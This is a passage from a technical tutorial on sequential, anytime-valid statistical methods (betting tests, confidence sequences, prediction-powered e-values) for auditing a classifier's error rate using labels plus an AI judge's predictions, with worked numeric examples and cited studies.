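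*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) compares several such strategies. It also proves that any process that is a fair game for every sequence of observations between 0 and 1 with mean m has the form 1 + b(error − m), for some predictable choice of bets. Because the observations can take any value between 0 and 1, the test also applies to graded losses, such as a penalty of 0.3 for a mild mistake. The labels need not be independent, as long as the chance of an error, given everything seen so far, is at most m under the null. A filter whose error rate is sometimes above m and sometimes below it needs a test of the average over time.

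### From tests to a confidence sequence

To estimate the error rate, which an alarm at 15% does not reveal, the auditor can play a separate betting game against every possible rate m at once, with negative bets where she expects the true rate to be below m. The finite-sample interval described earlier works this way, discarding every m for which her wealth has reached 1/α. She now reports the remaining values of m after every label instead of once at the end.

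The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, all contain the true value. The auditor can play infinitely many games without correcting for multiple testing, because the intervals miss the true value only if the game at the true rate reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits that chance to 5%. When any other game reaches 20, she discards a wrong value.

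Suppose she uses the simple running estimate in every game, and after 400 labels the filter has made 40 errors. The 95% confidence sequence for accuracy then runs from 83.9% to 94.5%. The ordinary interval runs from 87.1% to 92.9%, but it is valid only if she looks once, at 400. The confidence sequence is valid whenever she stops, and Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that its coverage holds even if she picks the time with hindsight. If the error rate is constant, she may also keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit seen so far, because with 95% probability all the intervals contain the true accuracy.

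The bets determine how the intervals narrow. If the bet in each game never changed, the interval would stop shrinking at some positive width, because a bet chosen for a distant alternative gains nothing when the true value is close to the one being tested. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore recommend bets that shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√(t ln t). *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) shows that older intervals, including Hoeffding's, correspond to particular ways of betting, and that good betting strategies give intervals nearly as narrow as possible.

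### Asymptotic confidence sequences

The betting method needs observations with known limits. An ordinary interval needs only an average and an estimated standard deviation, which makes it usable for many more quantities. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, offer the same convenience for continuous monitoring. After t observations with mean θ̂ and standard deviation σ̂, their interval is

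θ̂ ± σ̂ × √[(2(tκ² + 1)/(t²κ²)) × ln(√(tκ² + 1)/α)],

where κ is a positive constant that the auditor sets in advance.

The formula comes from a gambler who bets on normally distributed data. Let S be the sum of t independent normal observations with mean 0 and variance 1. For any stake u, the wealth exp(uS − u²t/2) is a fair game. Spreading the initial unit over all stakes, according to a normal distribution with standard deviation κ, gives a total wealth of

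exp(κ²S²/(2(tκ² + 1)))/√(tκ² + 1).

Solving for the values of S that keep this below 1/α, and dividing by t, gives the half-width. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that the same formula applies to other data, because their sums stay close enough to a sum of normal variables simultaneously at all late times. The proof requires a condition slightly stronger than finite variance.

The constant κ determines the number of labels at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. A good choice for a target of t* labels is κ = √[(−2 ln α + ln(1 − 2 ln α))/t*], which gives 0.14 for 400 labels and a 95% level. The table uses this value and an accuracy of 90%.

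| Labels | Ordinary interval | Asymptotic confidence sequence | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 5.9 points | ± 9.8 points | 1.66 |
| 400 | ± 2.9 points | ± 4.6 points | 1.55 |
| 1,600 | ± 1.5 points | ± 2.3 points | 1.60 |
| 40,000 | ± 0.3 points | ± 0.5 points | 1.82 |

Howard and colleagues likewise found that one of their exact sequences stayed within twice the width of ordinary intervals over five orders of magnitude in sample size. At 400 labels, where the ratio of widths is lowest, matching an ordinary interval's width would still take about 2.4 times as many labels. For a filter that is right on 360 of 400 decisions, the one-sided version of the formula gives a lower bound on accuracy of about 85.8%. This is below the 87% threshold, so the auditor could not yet approve the filter, though the single fixed-sample test allowed her to.

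An asymptotic confidence sequence has a weaker guarantee at early times than an exact one. An exact sequence limits the chance that any of its intervals, from the first label on, misses the true value. For an asymptotic sequence, Waudby-Smith and colleagues require only that some exact sequence exists, centred on the same estimates, and that the ratio of the two widths approaches 1 as t grows. The definition doesn't specify how many labels this takes, and it gives no guarantee at any particular t.

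With right-or-wrong labels, the early failure is certain. After one label the estimate is 0% or 100% and the standard deviation is zero, so the interval is a single point that misses the true accuracy. If the filter errs on 1% of messages, the first 100 labels contain no error about 37% of the time, and the interval is then still a single point at 100%. In a simulation, Waudby-Smith and colleagues began checking after 30 observations, and the chance that their 90% sequence had ever missed the truth stayed below 10% through 10,000 observations. An auditor of an accurate classifier would have to start checking much later than that, once the sample contains a reasonable number of errors, or use the betting sequence until then.

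A second version of the formula builds in the late start. The auditor reports nothing before a chosen number of labels t₀, and from then on reports

θ̂ ± σ̂ × √[(a² + ln(t/t₀))/t],

where a is 2.80 for a 95% level. The half-width is 2.80 standard errors at t₀, 3.03 at four times t₀ and 3.52 at a hundred times t₀. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, state the guarantee for such sequences in terms of the starting time: the chance of a miss at any point from t₀ onwards approaches α or less as t₀ grows. The interval has to widen with t₀ held fixed in this way because the auditor may continue forever. If she knows that she will stop by a certain point, such as ten times t₀, Mathis and Waudby-Smith give up coverage after it in return for narrower intervals before it. With no monitoring period at all, their formula reduces to the ordinary interval of 1.96 standard errors.

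## Sequential tests that use predictions

The anytime-valid tests in the previous section used labels alone. At 400 labels, allowing the auditor to look every morning made her interval about 1.55 times as wide, equivalent to losing more than half of her labels. The judge's predictions can make up for some of this loss if the correction for the judge's errors remains valid under repeated looks. The auditor can apply the correction to every bet, which gives a test that is exact at any stopping time, or she can apply it to the estimate and put an asymptotic confidence sequence around the result.

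### Correcting every bet

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, consider a stream in which the auditor sees every message and the judge's verdict on it, but gets labels for only some messages. She labels each message at random with probability π. As before, ξ is 1 if she labels the message and 0 if not.

Let g(error) = 1 + b(error − m) be the factor by which the ordinary betting test multiplies her wealth, where m is the highest acceptable error rate. The judge supplies a predicted error, which is 1 if it fails the filter's decision and 0 if it passes it. The new factor is

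g(predicted error) + [g(error) − g(predicted error)] × ξ/π.

The bettor first bets on each message as if the verdict were true. If the message is labelled, she then adds the difference between the bet's payoff under the label and its payoff under the verdict, multiplied by 1/π, the same inverse-probability weight that active inference applies to estimates.

The proof that the test stays valid takes two steps. Fix a message, its true outcome and everything that happened before it. The coin gives ξ = 1 with probability π, so the correction averages π × [g(error) − g(predicted error)]/π, and the whole factor averages

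g(predicted error) + g(error) − g(predicted error) = g(error).

The new factor therefore has the same mean over messages as the factor in a test that labels every message. Under the null hypothesis, that mean is at most 1 given the past. If the factors are also never negative, their running product is an e-process, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

The argument requires the judge, the bet and π to be fixed only by the time the message arrives. All three may depend on earlier messages, so the auditor can retrain the judge after every label, without a separate training sample or the ten judges of cross-prediction. But she must compute the factor with the old judge before training on the new label. Otherwise the correction would understate the judge's errors, as it does when a fixed-sample audit reuses its labels for training.

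The proof does not require g to be a bet on an error rate, so any test whose evidence is a product of bounded factors has a corrected version. Csillag and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data with a search for causal links among six variables, three of which were expensive to measure. They collected the expensive ones for 10% of the observations. The search found no links when it used only the complete observations. With the corrected test, it found more than half of the links, as many as it found with all the data.

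### The cap on the bet

A product of factors is an e-process only if no factor is negative, and the correction can make one negative. The dangerous case is a labelled message on which the judge reported an error and the filter was right. The factor is then

1 − b × (1/π − 1 + m),

which stays at or above zero only if

b ≤ π/(1 − π(1 − m)).

If the auditor labels 0.5% of messages and m is 15%, the largest bet she can place is 0.00502. Without predictions, her best bet against a filter with a 25% error rate was 0.784, about 156 times as large. She would have to label 47% of messages to place that bet with predictions.

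Small bets make wealth grow slowly. If the judge is perfect and the filter's error rate is 25%, log wealth grows by about 0.0005 per message at the cap, so wealth reaches 20 after about 6,000 messages, of which she labels 30. Using only the labelled messages, she would need 89 labels, which take about 17,700 messages to collect at a labelling rate of 0.5%.

The next table gives the typical number of labels needed to reach a wealth of 20 at various error rates. It assumes the auditor labels 0.5% of messages and knows the best bet. The running judge passes 97% of right decisions and 20% of wrong ones.

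| True error rate | Labels alone | Running judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 893 | 427 | 101 |
| 20% | 332 | 174 | 60 |
| 25% | 89 | 58 | 30 |
| 35% | 25 | 22 | 15 |

Predictions help most when the filter is only slightly worse than allowed. With a perfect judge, the number of labels needed is roughly ln(20) divided by the gap between the true rate and m. With labels alone, it is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that gap, so it about quadruples when a small gap is halved.

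Even with a perfect judge, the betting test needs 30 labels, mostly because it can't assume the judge is accurate. If the judge reports errors on 25% of messages and the true rate is only 15%, at least 10% of messages must be false reports. A random sample of n labels would miss all of them with probability at most 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 29 labels, almost the same number the betting test needs.

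An imperfect judge also makes large bets risky. With a bet of 0.005, just under the cap, one labelled message on which the judge wrongly reported an error multiplies the auditor's wealth by about 0.004. At the cap itself, such a message reduces her wealth to zero, and it can never recover. The judge in the running example falsely reports errors on 2.25% of messages when the filter's error rate is 25%, so an auditor who bet at the cap would go bankrupt within 30 labels about half the time. Her type-I error would still be at most 5%, but her power would be poor. The best bet for this judge is about 0.0039. At that bet, a false report reduces her wealth by 78%, and a labelled error that the judge missed multiplies it by 1.8.

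She can limit the effect of the judge's mistakes by replacing its verdicts with probabilities. About 90% of the decisions this judge fails are wrong, as are about 6% of those it passes. Using 0.90 and 0.06 as the predicted errors reduces the typical number of labels from 58 to 52. This serves the same purpose as the weight λ, since it shrinks the predictions towards their average.

The auditor can save more labels by choosing which messages to label. Csillag and colleagues require π to be at least the floor set by the bet on every message. This is stricter than necessary for a test of whether the error rate is too high, because only a false report of an error can make a factor negative. On messages that the judge passes, the auditor could skip labelling and use g(0), the smallest value that g can take. This can only understate her wealth, so the test stays valid. If she uses the same 0.5%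 labelling budget only on messages that the judge fails, the test needs about 29 labels instead of 58 with the running judge, and about 8 instead of 30 with a perfect one. However, errors that the judge misses no longer count, so the test may never reject if the filter is only slightly worse than allowed. A two-sided confidence sequence needs labels on both the messages that the judge passes and those it fails.

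Csillag and colleagues say their method often cuts the cost of data 100-fold to 1,000-fold, compared with labelling every example in the stream. But an auditor who wants a decision can stop labelling once she has it, so for her the fair comparison is 30 or 58 labels with the corrected test against 89 with full labelling. Labelling every message would also give her a decision after 89 messages, while the corrected test needs thousands. The method suits a stream in which messages are plentiful and a delay is harmless.

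### Estimating the prevalence of diabetes

Csillag and colleagues tested the method on American health-survey data. Measuring the share of people with diabetes requires medical records, so they estimated it with the help of answers to about twenty simple questions on topics such as blood pressure, smoking and weight. They revealed the true outcome for about 1% of respondents and trained the prediction model as the outcomes arrived. To get a confidence sequence, they ran one betting game for each candidate prevalence, as in the previous section, and capped every bet to suit the 1% labelling rate.

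Csillag and colleagues compared this interval with three alternatives. Imputation gave a narrow interval that missed the true prevalence. The betting method on the labelled respondents alone gave a valid but wider interval. The original prediction-powered interval was also wider, even though it is valid only at a fixed sample size and relies on the normal approximation. They suspect this is because the original method had to set aside some of the few labels to train its model, while the sequential one used every label both to train the model and to compute the interval.

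This is good evidence that retraining is valuable when no ready-made judge exists. It is weaker evidence about interval widths in general, because the paper plots the comparison for one dataset and does not report average widths over many runs. An auditor who already has a good judge would lose nothing to splitting, so the original method would look better in her case.

A theorem by Csillag and colleagues gives some reassurance about power. It shows that the average growth of the test's log wealth falls short of a fully labelled test's by at most a constant times the average distance between predictions and outcomes. The fully labelled test must use the same capped bets, so the theorem does not account for growth lost to the cap.

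### A confidence sequence around the corrected estimate

Kilian and colleagues recompute the tuned estimate θ̂(λ) as labels arrive and build around it the asymptotic confidence sequence that Waudby-Smith and colleagues derived for an ordinary average. The only change is that σ̂² now estimates n times the variance of the prediction-powered estimate. The rest of the formula depends only on n, α and the constant κ, so the judge's predictions narrow the sequence by the same proportion as they reduce the standard error. The gain in effective labels is therefore the same as in a fixed-sample audit.

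The proof has to show that the prediction-powered estimate stays close to an average of normal variables at all late times, even though the auditor estimates λ from the same labels. Estimating λ adds an error equal to the error in λ times the difference between the average verdicts on the labelled sample and the pool. Both factors shrink as labels arrive, and Kilian and colleagues show that their product becomes negligible compared with the width of the interval. So λ need not be predictable, and the auditor may re-estimate it each morning from all her labels.

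The table compares how much continuous monitoring widens a 95% interval with how much the judge's predictions narrow it. It gives half-widths for a filter with 90% accuracy and 400 labels, with κ tuned for that number of labels.

| Gain in effective labels | One planned look | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | ± 2.9 points | ± 4.6 points |
| 1.2 times | ± 2.7 points | ± 4.2 points |
| 1.5 times | ± 2.4 points | ± 3.7 points |
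| 2.24 times (running judge) | ± 2.0 points | ± 3.0 points |

With the judge from the running example, the auditor can look as often as she likes and have almost the same precision as someone who looked once without a judge. To match that precision exactly, a judge must increase the effective number of labels by a factor of 2.4, which requires a squared correlation of about 0.59. Few judges in published experiments come close. A gain of 1.2 to 1.5 times is more typical, and it removes about a quarter to a half of the extra interval width that continuous monitoring adds.

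The judge in the running example is good enough to change the auditor's decision. After 400 labels, her estimate was 90%. The labels alone gave a one-sided lower bound of 85.8%, below the 87% threshold, so she could not approve the filter. With the judge, the bound is about 87.2%, so she can approve it. If the estimate stays near 90%, she can typically approve after about 345 labels with the judge, compared with about 795 without it.

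The corrected betting test gives a similar result. Suppose she goes through her 40,000 messages in random order, labels 1% of them, and tests the null hypothesis that accuracy is at most 87%. With the running judge and the best bet, her wealth reaches 20 after about 350 labels, or 35,000 messages. Without the judge, she would need about 700 labels. A single planned test with the same judge needs about 280 labels for 80% power, so continuous monitoring requires roughly 70 more. These figures assume that she knows the best bet or the best κ, and in practice she would need somewhat more labels.

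### How early the sequence can be trusted

Like the sequence for labels alone, this one has a guarantee only at late times. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point is arbitrary, and in most experiments they begin counting misses at 40 labels.

With an accurate judge, 40 labels are too few to start checking the interval. The judge in the running example errs on 4.7% of messages, so about one in seven samples of 40 contains no disagreement between judge and label, which makes the interval far too narrow. A fixed-sample audit runs this risk once, but an auditor who checks every morning runs it repeatedly, and one such interval is enough for a wrong approval. She should wait until the labels include a fair number of the judge's mistakes.

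In one simulation, the outcomes were normal with variance 1 and the predictions equalled the outcomes plus noise. When the noise was small, the sequences that gave the predictions full weight or a tuned weight did equally well, and both did far better than the sequence that used only the labels. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, the full-weight sequence did worse than the labels-only sequence, and the tuned sequence matched or beat every alternative.

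Kilian and colleagues also replayed three real datasets 1,000 times each, revealing the labels one by one, to estimate the average price of a flight, the share of Amazon land lost to deforestation and the share of galaxies with spiral arms. The last two are averages of yes-or-no outcomes, like accuracy. Predictions narrowed the confidence sequences in all three, and fewer than 10% of runs ever missed the true value after the starting point, consistent with the 90% level. The two yes-or-no datasets had plenty of both outcomes, so they don't test the method on a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs, where the sequence is most likely to miss the true value early.

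### A prior on the judge's average error

An auditor may believe before she starts that the judge's errors nearly cancel, which would make the rectifier close to zero. *FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) uses such a belief to narrow fixed-sample intervals, and Kilian and colleagues extend the idea to confidence sequences.

In the ordinary sequence, the gambler tests each candidate value of the rectifier by betting that the truth lies somewhere near that candidate. In the version with a prior, the gambler bets against every candidate that the truth lies near zero. If the judge is indeed nearly unbiased, this bet pays well against the candidates far from zero, and they drop out sooner. Let Δ̂ be the rectifier as estimated on the labelled sample, σ̂ the standard deviation of the judge's errors, and τ the standard deviation of a normal prior for the ratio of the true rectifier to the true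 standard deviation. The interval for the rectifier is

Δ̂ ± (σ̂/√n) × √[ln((nτ² + 1)/α²) + (Δ̂/σ̂)²/(τ² + 1/n)].

The last term widens the confidence sequence when the estimated rectifier is far from zero, the value the prior favors. It is zero when the estimated rectifier is zero and grows with its square. The sequence remains asymptotically valid whatever the prior, so a wrong prior makes it wider without reducing its asymptotic coverage.

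The table shows the size of that disadvantage. It assumes 400 labels, a 95% level, a pool so large that its average is known exactly, and τ = 0.05, which gives the prior as much weight as 400 labels. In the last two rows, all the judge's errors go in the same direction.

| Judge's average error | Half-width in standard errors | Compared with no prior (3.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.59 | 15% narrower |
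| 0.7 points (running judge) | 2.63 | 13% narrower |
| 2.2 points (the more lenient judge) | 2.89 | 5% narrower |
| 5 points | 4.15 | 37% wider |
| 10 points | 5.38 | 77% wider |

A prior can do much more harm than good. Priors with heavier tails, such as the Laplace and Student-t distributions, limit the harm. In a simulation by Kilian and colleagues with 100 labels, all the priors helped when the predictions were nearly unbiased and hurt when the bias was large, and the normal prior got worse fastest as the bias grew. On the three real datasets above, priors narrowed the confidence sequences further at moderate sample sizes. For a quantile of gene expression, where the predictions were worse, priors made the sequences wider than they were without one.

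These experiments used pools large enough to make their own uncertainty negligible, and the auditor may not have one. The method builds separate sequences for the pool's average and for the rectifier, splits the 5% between them and adds the two widths. With the judge from the running example at full weight and an unlimited pool, the prior would cut her half-width from 3.3 points to 2.8. With her 40,000 messages and a split of 0.5% and 4.5%, the pool's uncertainty raises the half-width to about 3.5 points, which is wider than the 3.3 she would get without the prior. Ten times as many messages would bring it down to about 3.1.

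### What each method requires

The two methods suit different data.

| | Corrected bets | Asymptotic sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | A known chance of a label for each message as it arrives, no lower than the bet allows | Random labelled examples; the pool may exist from the start |
| Guarantee | Exact at every stopping time | Approximate, and only from a late enough start |
| Judge | May learn from all earlier labels | Fixed in advance |
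| Weight λ | Chosen before each label | Estimated from all labels so far |
| Changes over time | Allowed, if the null covers every step | Not covered; examples must come from one distribution |

Kilian and colleagues point out that the corrected bets do not apply when the auditor starts with a large pool of messages and then receives a stream of labels. Here the messages in the pool have no chance of a label and those in the stream are certain to get one, so she has no coin flip on which to base the correction. If she controls the labelling, she can avoid the problem by flipping a coin to decide which messages in the pool to label, as in the 1% example above. She cannot do so if the labels come from elsewhere, such as an earlier project.

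Her choice also depends on how rare the judge's errors are. With only a handful of disagreements, the asymptotic sequence is unreliable, and an exact test is better despite its restrictions. Once there are dozens of disagreements, the asymptotic sequence is simpler to run and she can tune it freely.

### Replacing verdicts with sets

Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction*, try to remove the coin. Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers and uses labelled data to calibrate how often the set contains the truth. For each message, the set here would be "error", "right" or both. Let Err be the miss rate, the chance that the set leaves out the truth. The auditor takes the smallest error in the set, 0 or 1, and multiplies her wealth by

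1 + b(smallest error − Err − m).

Subtracting Err makes up for the times the set is wrong, so the factor averages at most 1 under the null. She needs no labels for the messages in the stream, and the labelling rate no longer caps the bet.

The gain looks large. Suppose the filter's error rate is 25% and the auditor uses the set "error" when the running judge fails a decision and "both" when it passes one. The sets miss the truth on 2.25% of messages and the judge fails 22.25% of decisions, so the test compares 22.25% with 17.25%. The auditor's wealth typically reaches 20 after about 370 messages, compared with 11,700 for the corrected bets.

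The theory takes Err as given, but in practice she must estimate it from labels. With 400 labels and a true miss rate of 2.25%, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Suppose the filter's error rate is exactly 15%, the judge catches every error, and its sets still miss the truth on 2.25% of messages. If she enters 1.25% for Err, her wealth typically reaches 20 after about 8,300 messages, and she raises a false alarm. More unlabelled messages make this worse, as with imputation. She could instead enter a cautious upper limit for Err, but then the type-I error must also allow for the chance that the limit is too low.

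The experiments do not show clearly how much this matters. In one, on the prevalence of phishing websites, the conformal interval was narrower than both the tuned prediction-powered interval and the one with a prior. In another, on median gene expression, its width fell between theirs. The conformal method also monitored a model on a simulated stream without random labelling at each step. It loosens the labelling condition, but if the data drift, it needs a new assumption, that the miss rate is right at every step. Methods that recalibrate the sets as labels arrive usually control only the long-run average of that rate.

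### One bet for each label

The auditor can also keep exact validity when the pool exists from the start. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method for checking the labels in a fixed dataset. Its original use is wildlife records from Kenya, whose species labels determine payments to landowners. The auditor would treat the 40,000 messages as the dataset and the filter's decisions as the submitted labels, so the share of wrong labels would be the filter's error rate.

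ATLAS places one bet for each label instead of one for each message. Before each check, it predicts the error rate of the whole dataset, using the true outcomes where it has them and predictions elsewhere. If the auditor picks the next message uniformly at random, the observation she bets on is, at the beginning,

X = (predicted error rate of the dataset) + (error − predicted error on the chosen message).

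The average of X is the true error rate of the dataset, however poor the predictions are. If she picks some messages more often than others, she scales the second bracket to compensate. She then multiplies her wealth by 1 + b(X − m). The predictions and the selection probabilities may change after each check, as long as they depend only on earlier checks. The sequence is valid at any sample size and any stopping time.

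This removes the need to toss a coin for every message, but the judge's rare errors still limit the bet. With a perfect judge, a 25% error rate and m = 15%, the largest safe bet is 1.11. Each label then multiplies her wealth by 1.11, and reaching 20 takes 29 labels. With the running judge it takes about 57. The corrected bets needed 30 and 58, so the new limit on the bet requires almost as many labels as the old one.

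Choosing well which records to check can save much more. ATLAS groups the records, for instance by submitted species and camera station, and uses past checks to learn where mistakes are common. It then checks large groups with uncertain labels more often, with some random checking so that any record can be selected. On 33,403 Kenyan labels, Lin and colleagues measured how many checks were needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. Over 100 runs, ATLAS needed a median of 603, compared with 4,021 for an earlier confidence sequence that uses no predictions. A fixed-sample interval based on the normal approximation needed 1,481, even with the true variance supplied. Here, predictions and targeting saved more checks than continuous monitoring added.

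The Kenyan data suit the method because the mistakes cluster strongly by camera station, and a model can learn where they occur. Targeted checks also needed fewer labels than random ones on three other datasets, of images and of names in text. ATLAS had the lowest median number of labels among the anytime-valid methods on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a rival had a lower median but reached the required precision in only three-quarters of runs, while ATLAS reached it in every run.

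ATLAS measures the error rate on the pool in hand. An auditor who wants the error rate on future messages has to add a margin for the difference between the pool and the population. For a pool of 40,000 messages and a filter with 90% accuracy, that margin is about 0.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. She also has to assume that future messages will resemble the pool.

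## Tests that bet on the predictions themselves

The corrected bets and the asymptotic sequence both use labels to remove the judge's bias. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, do not remove it. Their test compares predictions on new data with the same procedure's predictions on reference data for which the null hypothesis is true. If the procedure is biased in the same way on both, the bias does not harm the test.

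Suppose the auditor's current filter has run long enough that she knows its accuracy is 90% and has a large record of its decisions, with the right answers and the judge's verdicts. She now tests a rival filter, and her null hypothesis is that its accuracy is at most 90%. Each day she collects 15 labelled and 100 unlabelled decisions by the rival, all with the judge's verdicts.

### The imputed e-value

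Each day's test has four steps:

1. Fit a model to the 15 labelled decisions that predicts from the judge's verdict whether the filter is right.
2. Use the model to predict 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) for each of the 100 unlabelled decisions, and compute the score R₀, the sum of exp(γ × prediction). The constant γ is positive, so more predictions of 1 give a higher score.
3. Draw M datasets of the same size and form from the record of the current filter. Repeat the first two steps on each, fitting a new model every time, to get the scores R₁ to R_M.
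4. Multiply the wealth by the imputed e-value,

e = (M + 1) × R₀/(R₀ + R₁ + … + R_M).

The auditor rejects the null when her wealth reaches 20. She may change γ from day to day if she uses only past data to choose it.

This example uses ten unlabelled decisions, γ = 1 and M = 3. The last column shows the e-value each dataset would have had if it had been the observed one.

| Dataset | Predicted right | Score | e-value |
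|---|---|---|---|
| Observed (rival) | 7 of 10 | 22.03 | 1.13 |
| Null 1 | 5 of 10 | 18.59 | 0.96 |
| Null 2 | 6 of 10 | 20.31 | 1.04 |
| Null 3 | 4 of 10 | 16.87 | 0.87 |

The last column adds up to 4, and with M null datasets it always adds up to M + 1. If the rival's data come from the same distribution as the null data, the observed dataset is equally likely to be in any row, so all M + 1 e-values have the same mean, which must be 1. This holds regardless of the quality of the predictions, the size of the batches or the type of model. If the model is useless, its scores are uninformative in every row and the e-value stays near 1.

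The observed score has to appear in the denominator as well as the numerator. *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy, 2022) proves this for a similar test. Suppose every score is 1 or 3 with equal probability and M = 1. The plain ratio R₀/R₁ then averages 1.33 under the null, so the auditor's expected wealth would grow by a third each day without any evidence against it. The ratio 2R₀/(R₀ + R₁) averages exactly 1.

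Ramdas and Wang call this kind of statistic a soft-rank e-value, because its inverse is a smoothed version of a p-value based on ranks. The inverse is never smaller than that p-value, so the p-value is better for a single test. The e-value is useful because the auditor can multiply the e-values from different days.

With many null datasets, the formula reduces to a familiar bet. Let s be the share of unlabelled decisions that the model predicts to be right and s₀ its average under the null. The e-value is then close to

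1 + b(s − s₀),

where b rises from 0 towards 1/s₀ as γ grows. In the corrected tests the auditor bets on the label, and here she bets that the new data will produce more favourable predictions than the null data do.

### What a rejection means

The test detects any difference between the rival's data and the reference data. Several premises connect such a difference to accuracy:

1. If the two distributions are the same, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.
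2. A rejection is therefore evidence that the distribution of verdicts and right answers has changed.
3. That distribution has two parts, the filter's accuracy and the judge's error rates on right and wrong decisions.
4. If the judge's error rates are the same for both filters, only the accuracy can have changed.

The fourth premise is label shift, here between the reference data and the new data. Tenzer and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no data and a judge better than chance, the e-value's mean is at most 1 when the new accuracy is lower than the reference accuracy. The test is therefore valid for every accuracy in the auditor's null.

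The same data can also be used to test for changes within subgroups. Let x be the type of mail. The distribution of types and right answers depends on the mix of types and the filter's accuracy on each type. If the mix is the same in the new data, as concept shift assumes, a rejection means that accuracy has changed on at least one type. But suppose newsletters fall from 20% of mail to 10%, and the filter is right on 95% of ordinary mail and 70% of newsletters. Its overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92.5%, and the test would eventually reject even though accuracy on each type is the same.

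### When the judge favours one filter

Suppose the rival is less accurate than the current filter, at 88%, but makes the same kinds of mistakes as the judge. The judge passes 97% of either filter's correct decisions. It passes 20% of the current filter's wrong decisions and 50% of the rival's. It therefore passes 89.3% of all the current filter's decisions and 0.97 × 0.88 + 0.50 × 0.12 = 91.4% of the rival's.

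Suppose, for simplicity, that the fitted model copies the verdict. At the largest bet, the auditor's wealth typically grows by about 2.2% a day and reaches 20 after about 135 days, when she concludes that the rival's accuracy is above 90%. But her estimate of its accuracy from the some 2,000 labels she has by then is about 88%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Tenzer and colleagues use a fitted rule that also takes account of the accuracy in each labelled batch. With that rule and a threshold of one half, the false rejection still happens but takes about twice as long.

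Real judges do favour some models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that mark an answer as correct if it matches their own. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own provider. On a second leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 points.

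In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families chose between pairs of answers. Judges gave answers from their own family 6.7 points more support than judges from other families did. This bias in preferences may not carry over to questions with a checkable answer, and not every judge shows it. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a judge from the DeepSeek family scored answers about 0.12 higher than another judge did, whether or not the answers came from a DeepSeek model.

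As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, checking the judge's error rates on labels catches only large differences. Among 2,000 labeled decisions from a filter that is 88% accurate, about 240 are wrong. That is easily enough to detect that the judge passes 50% of wrong decisions instead of 20%. But a rise from 20% to 25% would be less than two standard errors, and it would appear in the test as a false gain in accuracy of about 0.8 points.

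### When the null distribution is an estimate

The test needs datasets from the null, but the auditor usually has only a finite record to draw them from, so they come from an estimated null. Tenzer and colleagues prove that the type-I error through step t is at most α plus the total variation distance between the true and estimated null distributions of all the data up to step t. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data came from the estimated null, the bets would be fair, and the wealth would reach 1/α with probability at most α. Under the true null, that probability can be larger by at most the total variation distance.

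The distance grows with every step because small errors in the null add up. Grünwald and colleagues, who proved the same kind of bound for their test, note that the bound becomes trivial if monitoring continues while the reference sample stays the same size. The test then loses its anytime guarantee. For example, an auditor who estimates the judge's pass rate for the current filter from only 400 decisions has about a one-in-six chance of getting a figure at least 1.5 points too low. With an error of 1.5 points and the largest bet, her wealth would typically reach 20 after about 185 days even if the rival filter were exactly as accurate as the current one.

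For yes-or-no data, Tenzer and colleagues give an explicit limit on the distance when new null data arrive at every step. The limit is so loose that, with 15 labelled points a step and 500 steps, it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing even if a million labelled null examples arrive at each step. The evidence that the test works with an estimated null is therefore empirical.

### Simulations

The simulations use yes-or-no outcomes, with a null accuracy of 50% and a true accuracy of 52%. Each step adds 15 labelled points and either 30 or 135 unlabelled ones, and the correlation between verdict and outcome is 0.3 or 0.7. Tenzer and colleagues used 128 null datasets per step and ran each test 500 times, for 500 steps each time. They found that using more than about 32 null datasets added little power.

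To help interpret the results, the next table gives the typical number of steps that the best possible tests would need, calculated for known accuracies and known judge error rates.

| Correlation | Unlabelled points per step | Labels alone | Corrected estimate, best weight | Best test that assumes label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 250 | 235 | 210 |
| 0.3 | 135 | 250 | 230 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 250 | 165 | 125 |
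| 0.7 | 135 | 250 | 140 | 45 |

The last column is lowest because, under label shift, a change in the judge's pass rate is itself evidence about accuracy, while the corrected estimate uses the verdicts only to reduce noise in the labels.

Tenzer and colleagues compared their test with a corrected betting test and with likelihood-ratio tests, which measure how much better an estimated alternative predicts the data than the null does. One likelihood-ratio test used the labels, and another used the verdicts. When correlation was weak, the imputed e-value beat all of these tests at most time steps with few unlabelled points, but added less with many. When correlation was strong, it eventually matched the test on verdicts with few unlabelled points, and with many, the test on verdicts quickly reached full power.

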